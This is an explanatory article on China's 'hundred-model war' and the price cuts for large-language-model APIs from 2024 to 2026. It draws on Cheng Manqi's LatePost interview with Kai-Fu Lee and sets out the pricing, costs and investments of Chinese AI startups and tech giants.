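# Cheng Manqi on China's hundred-model war and the 2024 price war among large language models

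## Cheng Manqi, LatePost and the hundred-model war

Cheng Manqi (程曼祺) is a Chinese journalist who covers artificial intelligence for LatePost (晚点), a business news outlet. She writes about the companies that build large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and similar general-purpose systems. From early 2023, so many Chinese companies released these models that people in the industry, and then the press, began to speak of a "hundred-model war" (百模大战). By mid-2024, the companies selling them were cutting prices. In January 2025, 01.AI, one of the best-known startups, announced that it would no longer try to build the largest models and that most of its training staff would join Alibaba. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, explained the change to Cheng and told her that 01.AI had dropped its plan for an even larger model in May or June 2024.

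### LatePost and the founder interview

LatePost began by covering China's biggest technology companies and later widened its range. Its chief editor, Huang Junjie, described the outlet in Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*, an undated interview. The newsroom then had 14 reporters and editors, and the business magazine Caijing held a minority stake. LatePost publishes largely through WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where most people open a story because a friend has shared it. WeChat also limits how many items an account can post in a day. Huang professed not to worry about page views, liked to read full interviews and transcripts, and planned to develop more long-form work. An outlet with few daily slots and an editor of those tastes is a natural home for the very long interview. (WeChat belongs to Tencent, one of the companies in the model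 business, so LatePost depends for its distribution on a firm it covers.)

Cheng's interview with Lee is a good example. Lee, a former president of Google China, became a venture capitalist and, in 2023, founded 01.AI. The financial site Wallstreetcn republished the interview and offers a machine translation, *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), which credits Cheng as author and LatePost as source at the end. The piece opens with the news and a summary of Lee's main claims, followed by several thousand words of questions and answers. The translation is rough. It renders LatePost as "Late Night", "Late Point" and "Later", sometimes within a few lines, and 01.AI as "Zero One".

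In the January conversation, the interviewer recalls a May 2024 LatePost interview in which Lee hoped to make 01.AI the Microsoft of the age of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). 01.AI announced a model called Yi-Large that month. *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4*, a China Daily article by a different Cheng (Cheng Yu, 2024), reports Lee's claim that the model beat GPT-4 in reasoning and five other respects. In January, Lee asks the interviewer, "Do you remember we talked about a plan" for a still larger model? This suggests that Cheng was also at the May interview, but it doesn't establish that she wrote it, so it is safer to credit that interview to LatePost.

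The same caution applies to Yan Junjie, the founder of another startup, MiniMax. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* quotes Yan as saying, in "a recent interview", that MiniMax would have gone open source on its first day if it could start over. The article doesn't name the interviewer, so the quote isn't evidence that Yan said this to Cheng.

Other outlets published similar pieces. In May 2023 Waves (暗涌) ran a long article on High-Flyer, a quantitative trading fund that had just named its new model-building arm DeepSeek. The English version is *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023). In February 2024 Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, described his plans in an interview with Overseas Unicorn, which is available in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. These companies were all private at the time, and a founder's own explanation was often the best available evidence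 of a company's strategy, though the founder also had the most to gain from a favourable account.

### The hundred-model war

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's State Council had already published a development plan in 2017 that aimed for parity with the world's best by 2020, and Chinese developers had released many more models in 2021 than in earlier years. But the researcher Alex Colville argues in *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms, that ChatGPT's popularity with Chinese users was what really pushed businesses to release their own models. These businesses also had the home market to themselves because the Chinese government blocks OpenAI's and Google's services, as The Information pointed out in 2023.

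Colville traces the name "hundred-model war" to developers and entrepreneurs, rather than to Cheng, in about March 2023. That month, an unnamed founder talked on the podcast OneMoreAI about China's need for its own large model and predicted that the rush would end with a few strong ones. The phrase does not appear in the translated January 2025 interview, where the closest wording is a question to Lee about having jumped into "this chaotic battle".

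The phrase 百模大战 ("hundred-model war") is familiar to Chinese readers because it changes one character, "regiment" to "model", in the name of the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战). In that 1940 campaign, Communist-led troops under Peng Dehuai fought the invading Japanese, and later official histories emphasized their courage. Journalists quickly adopted the new phrase. The Shanghai news site xinmin.cn used it in the headline of *"百模大战"抢滩智慧未来* (2023), published on 3 July, just before the city's World AI Conference. That September, a senior Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models", according to The Japan Times. Xinhua, the People's Daily and other state media used the phrase often, and state television included it in its list of the ten buzzwords of 2023.

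By then the phrase had two conflicting meanings. The founder on the podcast took a hundred models to mean that many would be eliminated. State media treated the number as good news in itself, a sign of a lively home industry at a time when American companies dominated the headlines. Colville thinks state media made the industry look better than it was, because many of the models were much alike and some companies seem to have launched one mainly to look active.

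The counts grew fast, but they measured different things. At the start of July 2023, the Shanghai report mentioned "dozens" of models from companies, universities and research institutes. In September, the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130, which The Japan Times put at 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for the United States. Those shares imply about 325 models worldwide and about 160 in the United States. Chinese companies had also announced dozens of industry-specific models beyond the 130. By mid-2024, Colville was reporting more than 300 models in China, of which government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

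Substantial models differ from the rest mainly in their pre-training. In this first and usually most expensive stage, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well across an enormous body of data. Doing this from scratch at the largest scale takes thousands of specialised chips. Some developers publish the weights of a finished model, known as an open-weight model, and anyone may download it, train it a little further on examples of good answers, and release the result under a new name. In 2023 models made this way could sound much like ChatGPT but had much less knowledge and reasoning ability. A count of models does not distinguish them from those trained from scratch. The trade press had noticed the similarity by June 2023, when *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (Lin Zhijia 林志佳, 2023) reported a complaint that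 recent Chinese models resembled one another and had got no further than launch events. Its headline included a joke about building models with PowerPoint.

Scaling laws supported the companies that did pre-train. These are observed patterns in which models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. The law for computing power is often written as L = k · C^(−α), where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the computing power spent on training, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power lowers the error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. The law therefore predicts steady improvement, but at a cost that multiplies with each step. One rich company might be able to pay for this, but it is less likely that dozens could, each paying separately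 for much the same thing.

Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, made this complaint at the World AI Conference in early July 2024. He said that large models had let China catch up with the cutting edge, but that there were now too many of them with too few practical uses. He called the hundred-model war "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power." On 4 July the People's Daily's website took the opposite view, saying that competition had become a "Hundred Model Price War" and treating this as evidence of continued innovation.

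Li had a model of his own to sell and would have benefited from fewer rivals, but his argument makes economic sense. Pre-training is a fixed cost, so ten companies that train ten near-identical models pay ten times for roughly one result. They also use up chips that American restrictions have made hard to get. But acting on the argument would require knowing in advance which models are redundant. In May 2023 High-Flyer was an odd entrant in a crowded field, a trading fund with no record of selling AI. At the end of 2024 its offshoot DeepSeek released an open model, trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and claimed that it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liu Peilin, in *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, a Caixin Weekly cover story of January 2025, noted how few resources that was for a model of such ability. Anyone who had narrowed the field to the obvious candidates in 2023 would very likely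 have cut DeepSeek.

### The six tigers and their larger rivals

By the end of 2024, investors and journalists had singled out six startups, the "six little tigers" (KrASIA calls them "dragons"), each valued at more than $1 billion. DeepSeek was not among them. The first four companies in the table, which draws on Liu, were each valued at more than 20 billion yuan, or a little under $3 billion.

| Company | Began | Founder or origin | Position around the end of 2024 |
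|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | June 2019 | Incubated at Tsinghua University | Nearly 1,000 staff; first Chinese startup to release a pre-trained language model of its own (August 2022) |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | About 400 staff; companion apps and a productivity assistant, at home and abroad |
| Baichuan | March 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan and Ru Liyun, formerly of the search company Sogou | About 400 staff; health care, education and finance |
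| Moonshot AI | April 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Kimi, a chatbot known for reading long texts; 36 million monthly users within a year |
| StepFun | April 2023 | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | About 300 staff; work with the phone makers Oppo and Honor |
| 01.AI | March 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee | Low-cost models, and software for businesses |

Four of the six date from about two months in spring 2023. At the end of that year, Lee told The Information that the industry was in its "qualifying round", in which a company had to prove it could build a good model. Revenue would come next, and eventually profit.

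A chatbot may earn money from subscriptions or advertising, but a business customer usually connects its own software to the model through an API (application programming interface) and pays by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The customer pays one price for each token it sends in and another, generally higher, price for each token the model produces. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, uses chips and electricity every time. The cost of inference per token is the lowest price a seller can charge without losing money. When buyers can hardly tell models apart, sellers compete on price, and this minimum becomes very important.

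The startups faced Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and runs online shops; Tencent, the owner of WeChat; Baidu, the search company; and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. All four were building large models and could pay for them with income from older businesses. According to Liu, this advantage soon showed. By November 2024 ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was the largest AI-native app in China, and by mid-December use of the model behind it had grown more than 33-fold in seven months. In her introduction to the Lee interview, Cheng writes that ByteDance was reported to be putting $7 billion into large models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model companies had raised between them.

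### What the questions bring in

Cheng makes that comparison in her own voice, but in most of the interview her view of the industry comes through in which questions she asks and how she words them.

After Lee says that a startup cannot beat large companies at burning money on bigger models, Cheng asks whether he therefore chose to "hug the big leg" in 01.AI's arrangement with Alibaba. The phrase is a Chinese idiom for attaching oneself to someone powerful. Lee accepts it ("that's fine") but describes the move as a brave decision that goes with the trend. Quoting Lee as saying that 01.AI hugged Alibaba's leg would therefore be at least partly wrong, because Cheng supplied the description and he only accepted it. Lee did, however, use the expression "soul-searching questions" about profit before Cheng did, and it appears in LatePost's headline.

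Later she asks how likely it is that China's large-model startups will fail completely. Lee replies that there is "no probability at all", since the companies are clever and well funded and will find their own directions. Cheng explains that by failure she meant that they would not become the next generation of giants, and that the existing giants would take most of what the technology produced. Lee says this would mean that applications built around AI were less disruptive than people imagine, and he does not expect it.

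Her second version is much harder for a startup to pass. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) mentions that Zhipu survived well enough to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but a company can go public and still leave most of the market to Alibaba and ByteDance.

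## How the May 2024 price war worked

On 6 May 2024, DeepSeek released V2 and charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million tokens for a version of its top model, Wenxin 4.0, according to KrASIA. By 22 May, Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek had each launched a cheap model, cut a price or given a model away. The figures and explanations for those weeks come from other outlets, not from Cheng.

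### The cuts in order

Zhipu followed DeepSeek on 11 May, cutting the price of GLM-3-Turbo, an entry-level model, from 5 yuan to 1 yuan per million tokens. It left its stronger GLM-4 at 100 yuan, according to *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (2024), by Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia of the government-affiliated think tank CCID.

On 15 May ByteDance launched its Doubao models and priced Doubao Pro, the main one for businesses, at 0.8 yuan. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, called this 99.3% below an industry average of 120 yuan, as Lv (2024) reported in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*. That figure is odd as an average, because it equals Baidu's price for Wenxin 4.0, and DeepSeek had already been charging 1 yuan for input for nine days.

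Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the price of Qwen-Long. Input fell from 20 yuan to 0.5 and output from 20 yuan to 2, according to Wu Yefan and Cui Shuang's *大模型为何纷纷降价* (2024) in Science and Technology Daily. The 97% cut in the headlines therefore applied only to input. About four hours later, Baidu made ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite free. Tencent then made the lite version of its Hunyuan model free and cut the price of the standard and pro versions by 50–70%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024). iFlytek also made a lite model free and charged the equivalent of 21 yuan per million input tokens for a better one, according to Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024).

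| May 2024 | Model | Before (yuan per million tokens) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 input, 2 output |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | new price | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 input, 20 output | 0.5 input, 2 output |
| 21 May | Baidu ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite | paid | free |
| By 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-standard | 10 input, 10 output | 4.5 input, 5 output |

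For Zhipu and ByteDance, the press reports gave one figure without saying whether it covered input or output.

A company that sends Qwen-Long a billion input tokens a month, perhaps to summarise documents, would have paid 20,000 yuan for them at the old price and 500 at the new one. The same input would cost 800 yuan on Doubao Pro, if ByteDance's figure was for input, and 1,000 on DeepSeek-V2. If the summaries came to 200 million output tokens, Alibaba's charge for them would fall from 4,000 yuan to 400, and the whole bill from 24,000 to 900. The total saving would still be about 96%, but output would rise from a sixth of the bill to nearly half.

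Customers who needed the strongest models saved much less. Wang and Wang found that the free models were mostly lightweight and that sellers had not changed their prices for high-performance and specialised multimodal models (which handle images as well as text). Sellers had also kept the same charges for fine-tuning, training and deploying models.

### Why V2 was cheap to run

An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to produce each token. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is split into smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 21 billion for any one token. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used, so each token takes about an eleventh of the computing that a dense model of the same size would need. All 236 billion parameters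 still have to be in the chips' memory, because the router might pick any expert.

DeepSeek also saved memory in attention, the mechanism a model uses to look back at earlier tokens as it writes each new one. The server stores a set of numbers for each earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and long documents and many simultaneous customers soon fill its memory. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, compresses each token's numbers into a much shorter list. It needed only 5–13% of the memory of the common design, according to Yu, who interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for Waves in July 2024. The same space can therefore hold roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens, so more customers can share a server and each pays for a smaller part of its hourly cost.

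Costs and prices were falling at other companies too. KrASIA reported that the inference cost of Baidu's Wenxin had fallen to 1% of its original level. Outside China, OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

But falling costs can't explain why so many companies cut prices in the same two weeks. ByteDance's launch came nine days after V2's release, and Alibaba's price cut came fifteen days after it. Neither company had time to redesign and retrain a large model the way DeepSeek had. Either their old prices had been far above cost, or their new prices were near or below cost, and both may well be true.

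### Selling near or below cost

A cloud company does not need its model to make money on its own. Wallstreetcn compared Alibaba's cheap models to bait that would draw companies into its "fishpond" of cloud services. Alibaba Cloud needed the customers because its quarterly revenue had grown only 3% in a year, to about 25.6 billion yuan, and Alibaba had promised a return to double-digit growth. Baidu let customers use some models for free but charged them for fine-tuning, data management and deployment on the same platform.

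If a billion input tokens cost Alibaba 1,000 yuan to process, it would lose 500 yuan a month on the customer described above. It would earn this back if the customer also bought 5,000 yuan of storage and computing at a 10% profit.

The money directly at stake was small anyway. Doubao was processing 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024, Tan said, and ByteDance had built it into more than 50 of its own businesses. If outside customers had paid for all those tokens at 0.8 yuan per million, ByteDance would have received 96,000 yuan a day, or about 35 million a year, which is what Alibaba Cloud took in roughly every three hours.

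It is harder to establish who sold below cost. Token fees certainly did not cover the costs of the free models. For Qwen-Long and Doubao Pro, the evidence is mostly statements from people with a commercial interest. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's price left a small profit, that the big companies' costs were much higher, and that the competition had turned into the kind of subsidy-burning familiar from the internet industry. Liang was in a good position to know DeepSeek's costs, but not Alibaba's. Tan attributed the cuts to technical improvements and said they were not just subsidies, which does not rule out some subsidy. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba gave a cost per token to support its new price.

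The most specific estimate comes from a KrASIA article translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. It calculated that a server at High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, could earn up to $35.40 an hour when fully used, with a gross margin above 70%. That implies a cost of at most about $10.60 an hour. If the server costs the same whether busy or idle, the margin drops to around 40% at half use and disappears at a little under a third, which shows why sellers wanted volume so badly. The estimate is compatible with Liang's "small profit", especially as a gross margin excludes research spending.

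Zhipu lost about 3.18 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, and MiniMax lost about 1.7 billion on revenue of 537 million, according to Huxiu's *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱”* (2026). Those losses cover everything the companies did, including pre-training, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies lost money on individual API requests.

### How the startups responded

On 21 May, the day Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long, Lee said that 01.AI would not match the cuts and would keep Yi-Large at 20 yuan per million tokens. Qwen-Long had cost the same until that day, but Yi-Large now cost forty times as much for input and ten times as much for output. "We will absolutely not benchmark ourselves against pricing like this", Lee said, in a remark that Wu and Cui quote in Chinese. Holding the price made sense only if customers thought Yi-Large was much better than the cheaper models, and at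 about the same time 01.AI was giving up its plan for an even larger model.

Fu Sheng, the head of the app maker Cheetah Mobile, drew a harsher conclusion on social media, writing that the cuts more or less meant large-model startups must find a new business model. Wang and Wang write that a startup that joined the price war would burn through its cash, while one that stayed out could lose its customers, and with them its chance of raising more money. Alibaba held shares in some of the startups it was undercutting.

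Several founders were more cheerful in public. At a Beijing conference in June, covered in Cheng Yu's *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (China Daily, 2024), Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that very cheap models would become infrastructure, like water and electricity. Baichuan's Wang Xiaochuan thought that companies that had trained models for fear of falling behind would now go back to using other people's, which would reduce waste. Li Dahai of the startup ModelBest admitted that the price war was partly marketing but expected prices to keep falling. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said that competition would eventually return to profitability, and that sellers could avoid a price war for business customers once AI did more of the work than people did. He put AI's share at perhaps 1%. Few chief executives would tell an industry conference that a rival's prices were ruining them, so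 these remarks are weak evidence of how the startups were coping. Wang's argument about waste is still a good one, and is close to Robin Li's complaint about too many models.

### Wider use

Tan made the most concrete case for cheap models. He told Wallstreetcn that companies had been afraid to experiment because 90% of innovative projects failed, and that lower prices had cut the cost of one attempt from 800,000 yuan to 8,000. At that failure rate, the average cost of a success fell from 8 million yuan to 80,000. This calculation assumes that the model is the main expense, which may not be true for a company that also has to clean up its data and retrain its staff.

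Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024), analysts at the research firm Gartner, predicted in *中国大语言模型启动价格战* that price cuts of more than 90% would have a very limited short-term effect on businesses, because deployment options were few, adoption was at an early stage and companies' cost structures were inflexible. But they expected work to move gradually to the cloud as prices kept falling.

Use grew enormously, and the 33-fold rise for Doubao's model came straight after the cuts. Alibaba would have needed forty times as many input tokens to earn the same revenue from them as before. Low prices probably made growth on this scale possible without being its only cause, since models improved over the same period and many consumers were using chatbots that had always been free to them.

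### Prices from late 2024 to late 2026

The cuts later reached models that sellers had not discounted in May. In December 2024 ByteDance introduced a Doubao model for images at 3 yuan per million tokens. Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs* (2025) reports that on December 31 Alibaba cut the price of its best image model, Qwen-VL-Max, by 85% to the same level, in its third round of cuts since May.

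DeepSeek, meanwhile, had begun to charge more for better models. In February 2025 it halved the price of its V3 model between 00:30 and 08:30, to 4 yuan per million output tokens, unwire.hk (2025) reported. The full price was therefore 8 yuan, four times that of V2. The discount makes sense for a company whose servers cost nearly as much idle as busy. Later that year DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half.

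A second price war followed in May 2026, when DeepSeek made permanent a 75% discount on V4-Pro, its strongest model. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that ByteDance and Tencent had to follow. Jungco (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* that the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut one model's price by up to 99%, and that the model's weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose more than tenfold to 1.7 trillion tokens. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, had criticised the price war shortly before Xiaomi began giving away 100 trillion tokens.

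Even then, some prices were rising. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, and Huxiu found that ByteDance had changed the price of its video generator, Seedance 2.0, three times in less than a month, taking a 15-second clip from 0.65 yuan to about 5 yuan.

At the end of June DeepSeek doubled its prices during Beijing's working hours, citing the need to distribute resources better. Outside those hours, its smaller V4-Flash still cost 1 yuan for input and 2 for output in early August, as Cheng Yu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services*. V2 had cost the same in May 2024, but V4-Flash was a much better model. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* placed it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on difficult coding tasks, at about 1% of the price for output. American companies were cutting prices too, and OpenAI had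 just reduced the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

Two weeks later DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's output price from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak times and $0.66 otherwise. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, describes this as an increase of more than four times, but that figure compares the new peak price with the old off-peak price. The off-peak price rose to about 2.4 times its previous level.

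The average price of Chinese models also rose, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 in 2026, according to researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, who converted different pricing schemes to a common basis. Comparable foreign models averaged about 117.8 yuan. Daily use in China had nearly quadrupled in six months, to about 500 trillion tokens in June, according to 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026), which declared the price war over. An average can rise because companies release larger, more expensive models, but DeepSeek raised prices on models already on sale.

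On 9 November, by contrast, Alibaba Cloud raised the monthly allowance on three of its four personal subscriptions by 74–78% without raising the fee, as 金融界 reported in *阿里云上调Token Plan个人版订阅额度* (2026). The cheapest plan still cost 39 yuan a month but now came with 20,000 credits instead of 11,500. On the most expensive plan, Alibaba raised the allowance by a ninth and cut the fee from 499 yuan to 312.

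## Alibaba and Tencent funding, and which startups survived

Alibaba was a shareholder in 01.AI when, in May 2024, it cut Qwen-Long's input price to a fortieth of what 01.AI charged for Yi-Large. It had also invested in Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Baichuan, and was in contact with StepFun about a new funding round, according to the business magazine 中国企业家 (China Entrepreneur). Tencent, which sells its own Hunyuan models, had backed the second-largest number of general-purpose model companies.

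### Investors with rival models

| 2024 | Startup | Investor | Reported amount | Startup's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moonshot AI | Alibaba, leading a round of more than $1 billion | about $800 million | about $2.5 billion |
| March | MiniMax | Alibaba, leading a round | at least $600 million for the whole round | more than $2.5 billion |
| Mid-year | Moonshot AI | Tencent | $300 million (rumoured) | $3.3 billion |

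The Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr reported Moonshot's February valuation, and Ben Jiang repeated it in English in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Jane Zhang (2024) reported the MiniMax terms in *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets*, and her sources warned that the terms could still change. Tencent already owned shares in MiniMax and had invested alongside Alibaba in Zhipu and Baichuan.

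Tencent's investment in Moonshot is less certain. *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI*, by Osawa and Liu, described talks at a valuation of $3 billion before the new money. Pandaily relayed market rumours of a $300 million investment from Tencent and a valuation of $3.3 billion. The two reports are consistent, since $3 billion plus $300 million is $3.3 billion, and would give Tencent a stake of about 9%.

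Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) states that the company invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for a preferred-stock stake of about 36%. At a $2.5 billion valuation, that money would have bought only 32%, so Alibaba probably paid less per share for part of its holding.

An investor whom China Entrepreneur calls Lin Chuan said that big companies financed their competitors because nobody knew who would win, and that a stake of one or two per cent was mostly a way of staying on good terms. This explains small stakes but hardly one of 36%. Another investor, Wang Xiangyun, pointed out that models were a small part of a big company's business, so it could profit from a successful startup by selling it infrastructure. The startups took money from several big companies and avoided choosing sides.

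Tencent held shares in Zhipu but still competed with it for business. An industry employee told the magazine that when an electric-car maker invited bids for a large-model project, Tencent asked for 8 million yuan, iFlytek for 7 million, and Zhipu for 3 million.

### How much of the money was cloud credit

Just under half of Alibaba's $800 million investment in Moonshot came as cloud computing credits, two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times. The cash part was therefore a little over $400 million. Alibaba declined to comment. The FT's 2024 article is available on Futunn as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. The estimate covers only Moonshot, not MiniMax or 01.AI.

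Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals in the United States, giving cash to a startup that agreed to spend it on their servers. Alibaba instead kept the credit portion in escrow and could count it as incoming revenue. This revenue mattered because its cloud business's quarterly sales had grown by only 3% in a year. If Moonshot used $400 million of credits evenly over a year, it would add about 0.7 billion yuan to each quarter's sales, roughly equal to all of that growth. Alibaba had also bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before American restrictions tightened, and wanted to earn money from them before newer chips made them less valuable.

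Alibaba's cloud credits gave Moonshot computing power, which a Chinese AI scientist told the newspaper was "actually more valuable than cash", because it was very hard to get access to a cluster of 10,000 chips and Alibaba had one. But Moonshot could spend the credits only with Alibaba. American investors and SoftBank, which had competed to fund the previous generation of Chinese AI companies, had mostly left, and one person with knowledge of the deals said that relying on domestic internet companies gave startups less bargaining power over the price of cloud services. Zhipu found one alternative in 2024, when it raised $400 million from a fund belonging to Saudi Aramco's venture arm.

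Founders also gave up ownership. China Entrepreneur called the size of Yang Zhilin's remaining stake in Moonshot a mystery. Lin noted how many shares the company had given up in Alibaba's round and said nobody knew whether it would end in a sale. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back before founders and staff do, so a sale at a low price hurts the investor less than the founder. But Alibaba's 36% stake wasn't a majority, and within months Moonshot was negotiating with Tencent, which Alibaba would have had good reason to stop if it had controlled the company.

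### Lee's explanation to Cheng

01.AI's dependence on Alibaba went further. When Cheng interviewed Kai-Fu Lee in January, rumours were circulating that 01.AI was short of money, had given up pre-training and was about to be bought. Lee said in the interview, as translated by Wallstreetcn, that 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud had set up an "Industry Large Model Joint Laboratory", and that most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff would join it as Alibaba employees. 01.AI would keep small teams for both and continue to pre-train models of moderate size. Lee denied seeking a buyer and said the arrangement was not an acquisition of assets, but would not disclose whether Alibaba was paying anything else.

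Cheng had heard two theories about Alibaba's motives, that it wanted to rescue its investment and that it wanted 01.AI's staff. Lee told her to ask Alibaba. She also pointed out that 01.AI had advertised its own infrastructure team as the source of its low costs, and that team was leaving. She asked why 01.AI should train small models at all when Alibaba already made models in several sizes. Lee answered that 01.AI's Yi-Lightning, released in October 2024 at a thirtieth of the price of GPT-4o, was still better value than any open model, and that 01.AI would make "pragmatic choices" if that changed.

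The larger model that 01.AI abandoned in May or June 2024 was to be called Yi-X-Large. Lee gave three reasons for the change of direction.

The first was that only large companies could keep building the largest models. Lee said that running 5,000 or 10,000 chips cost $200–300 million a year, and that a startup whose losses were five, ten or twenty times its revenue would fail when investors started asking questions. Training at that scale would have cost 14 to 21 times 01.AI's own 2024 revenue, which was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million.

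The second was falling returns to scale. In Lee's illustration, going from one chip to ten might give the value of 9.5 chips, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. Lee offered no measurements for these figures. The supply of new internet text was also running out. Lee judged that the next step would not earn back its cost, which is compatible with scaling laws holding exactly, because they already imply steeply rising costs.

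Cheng objected that the leading companies were still building very large models. Lee replied that these companies used them as "teachers". A large model can label examples and write synthetic data to train a smaller model, which the company then sells. 01.AI couldn't afford its own teacher, so it would use Alibaba's. This made technical sense, but it also meant that 01.AI would rely on Alibaba, one of its shareholders, for some of the training data for its next product.

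The third reason was that investors wanted revenue sooner. Companies such as SenseTime, from the earlier boom in image recognition, had operated for six to eight years before people asked whether their accounts were fit for a stock market listing. Large-model startups faced that question after two years because they spent money much faster. Cheng asked whether a company with an outstanding model could put the question off. "Of course," Lee said, but he added that no Chinese company had such a lead. When she suggested DeepSeek, he praised it and said that "we may need to observe further". Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched its American counterparts.

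On the day of the interview, ByteDance's model researchers were about to move into the Dinghao Building in Beijing, where Lee had founded 01.AI. Cheng mentions the move in her introduction to bring up ByteDance's reported $7 billion budget for 2025. Her claim that this budget exceeded the leading model companies' total funding looks plausible. ION Analytics' *Deal focus* counted rounds of about $300 million each at Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and Zhipu in the year to early 2024. Adding the 2024 deals above gives about $3.5 billion, though this leaves out StepFun, 01.AI and some later rounds. Cheng was also comparing one company's spending in one year with several companies' funding since they began.

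### Who takes the gains

Cheng asked whether the existing giants would take most of the gains even if the startups survived. Lee doubted it, drawing an analogy with the mobile internet. Phones had not changed search very much, so Google and Baidu stayed strong. But ride-hailing, short video and mobile payment needed a device that people carried and that could track their location, and these products gave new companies a chance. Lee expected the same from "AI-first" applications, which could not exist without a large model.

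Lee's argument is weak where it assumes that a new kind of product will belong to a new company. Chatbots are AI-first by Lee's own definition, and China's most used chatbot, Doubao, already belonged to ByteDance. Lee's answer also left out the possibility that a startup might succeed but much of the profit go to its big shareholders.

By March 2025 Lee had become much less hopeful about independent model makers. In a Bloomberg interview on 20 March, he guessed that the Chinese market would support three companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and perhaps a fourth. He said most markets had room for a winner that made a great deal of money and a runner-up that broke even, and then "everyone else who dies". That is the English wording in 01.AI's transcript. The Chinese version on the same page is gentler, allowing for a fifth company and saying only that most of the others could not count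 as successes.

Lee reasoned that the underlying models were becoming interchangeable and hard to sell, that open models made this worse, and that venture capitalists no longer wanted to pay for new ones. ByteDance could justify the expense because it could spread it over so many users. Lee was not a neutral forecaster, because 01.AI had launched a platform that Monday to help businesses use DeepSeek's models. The company had put the "pragmatic choices" of January into practice within ten weeks.

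Baichuan also pulled back in 2025, when Wang Xiaochuan dropped its work for the finance industry and concentrated on medicine. Two of the six tigers had left the contest to build the best general-purpose model, which was consistent with Lee's forecast. Then Zhipu and MiniMax went public, and Moonshot found investors for the kind of model that Lee had said nobody wanted to fund.

### Solvent on other people's money

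Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. China Daily reported that MiniMax's revenue rose from 24 million yuan in 2023 to 208 million in 2024 and 539 million in 2025. Its net loss for 2025 was 12.76 billion yuan, nearly 24 times its revenue, but most of this was an accounting effect. Companies often have to record investors' special shares as debt, so when a company becomes more valuable, the recorded debt grows and the accounts show a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Excluding this effect, MiniMax lost 1.92 billion yuan (Huxiu's figure was about 1.7 billion), or 3.6 times its revenue. Zhipu's loss of 3.18 billion yuan was 4.4 times its revenue.

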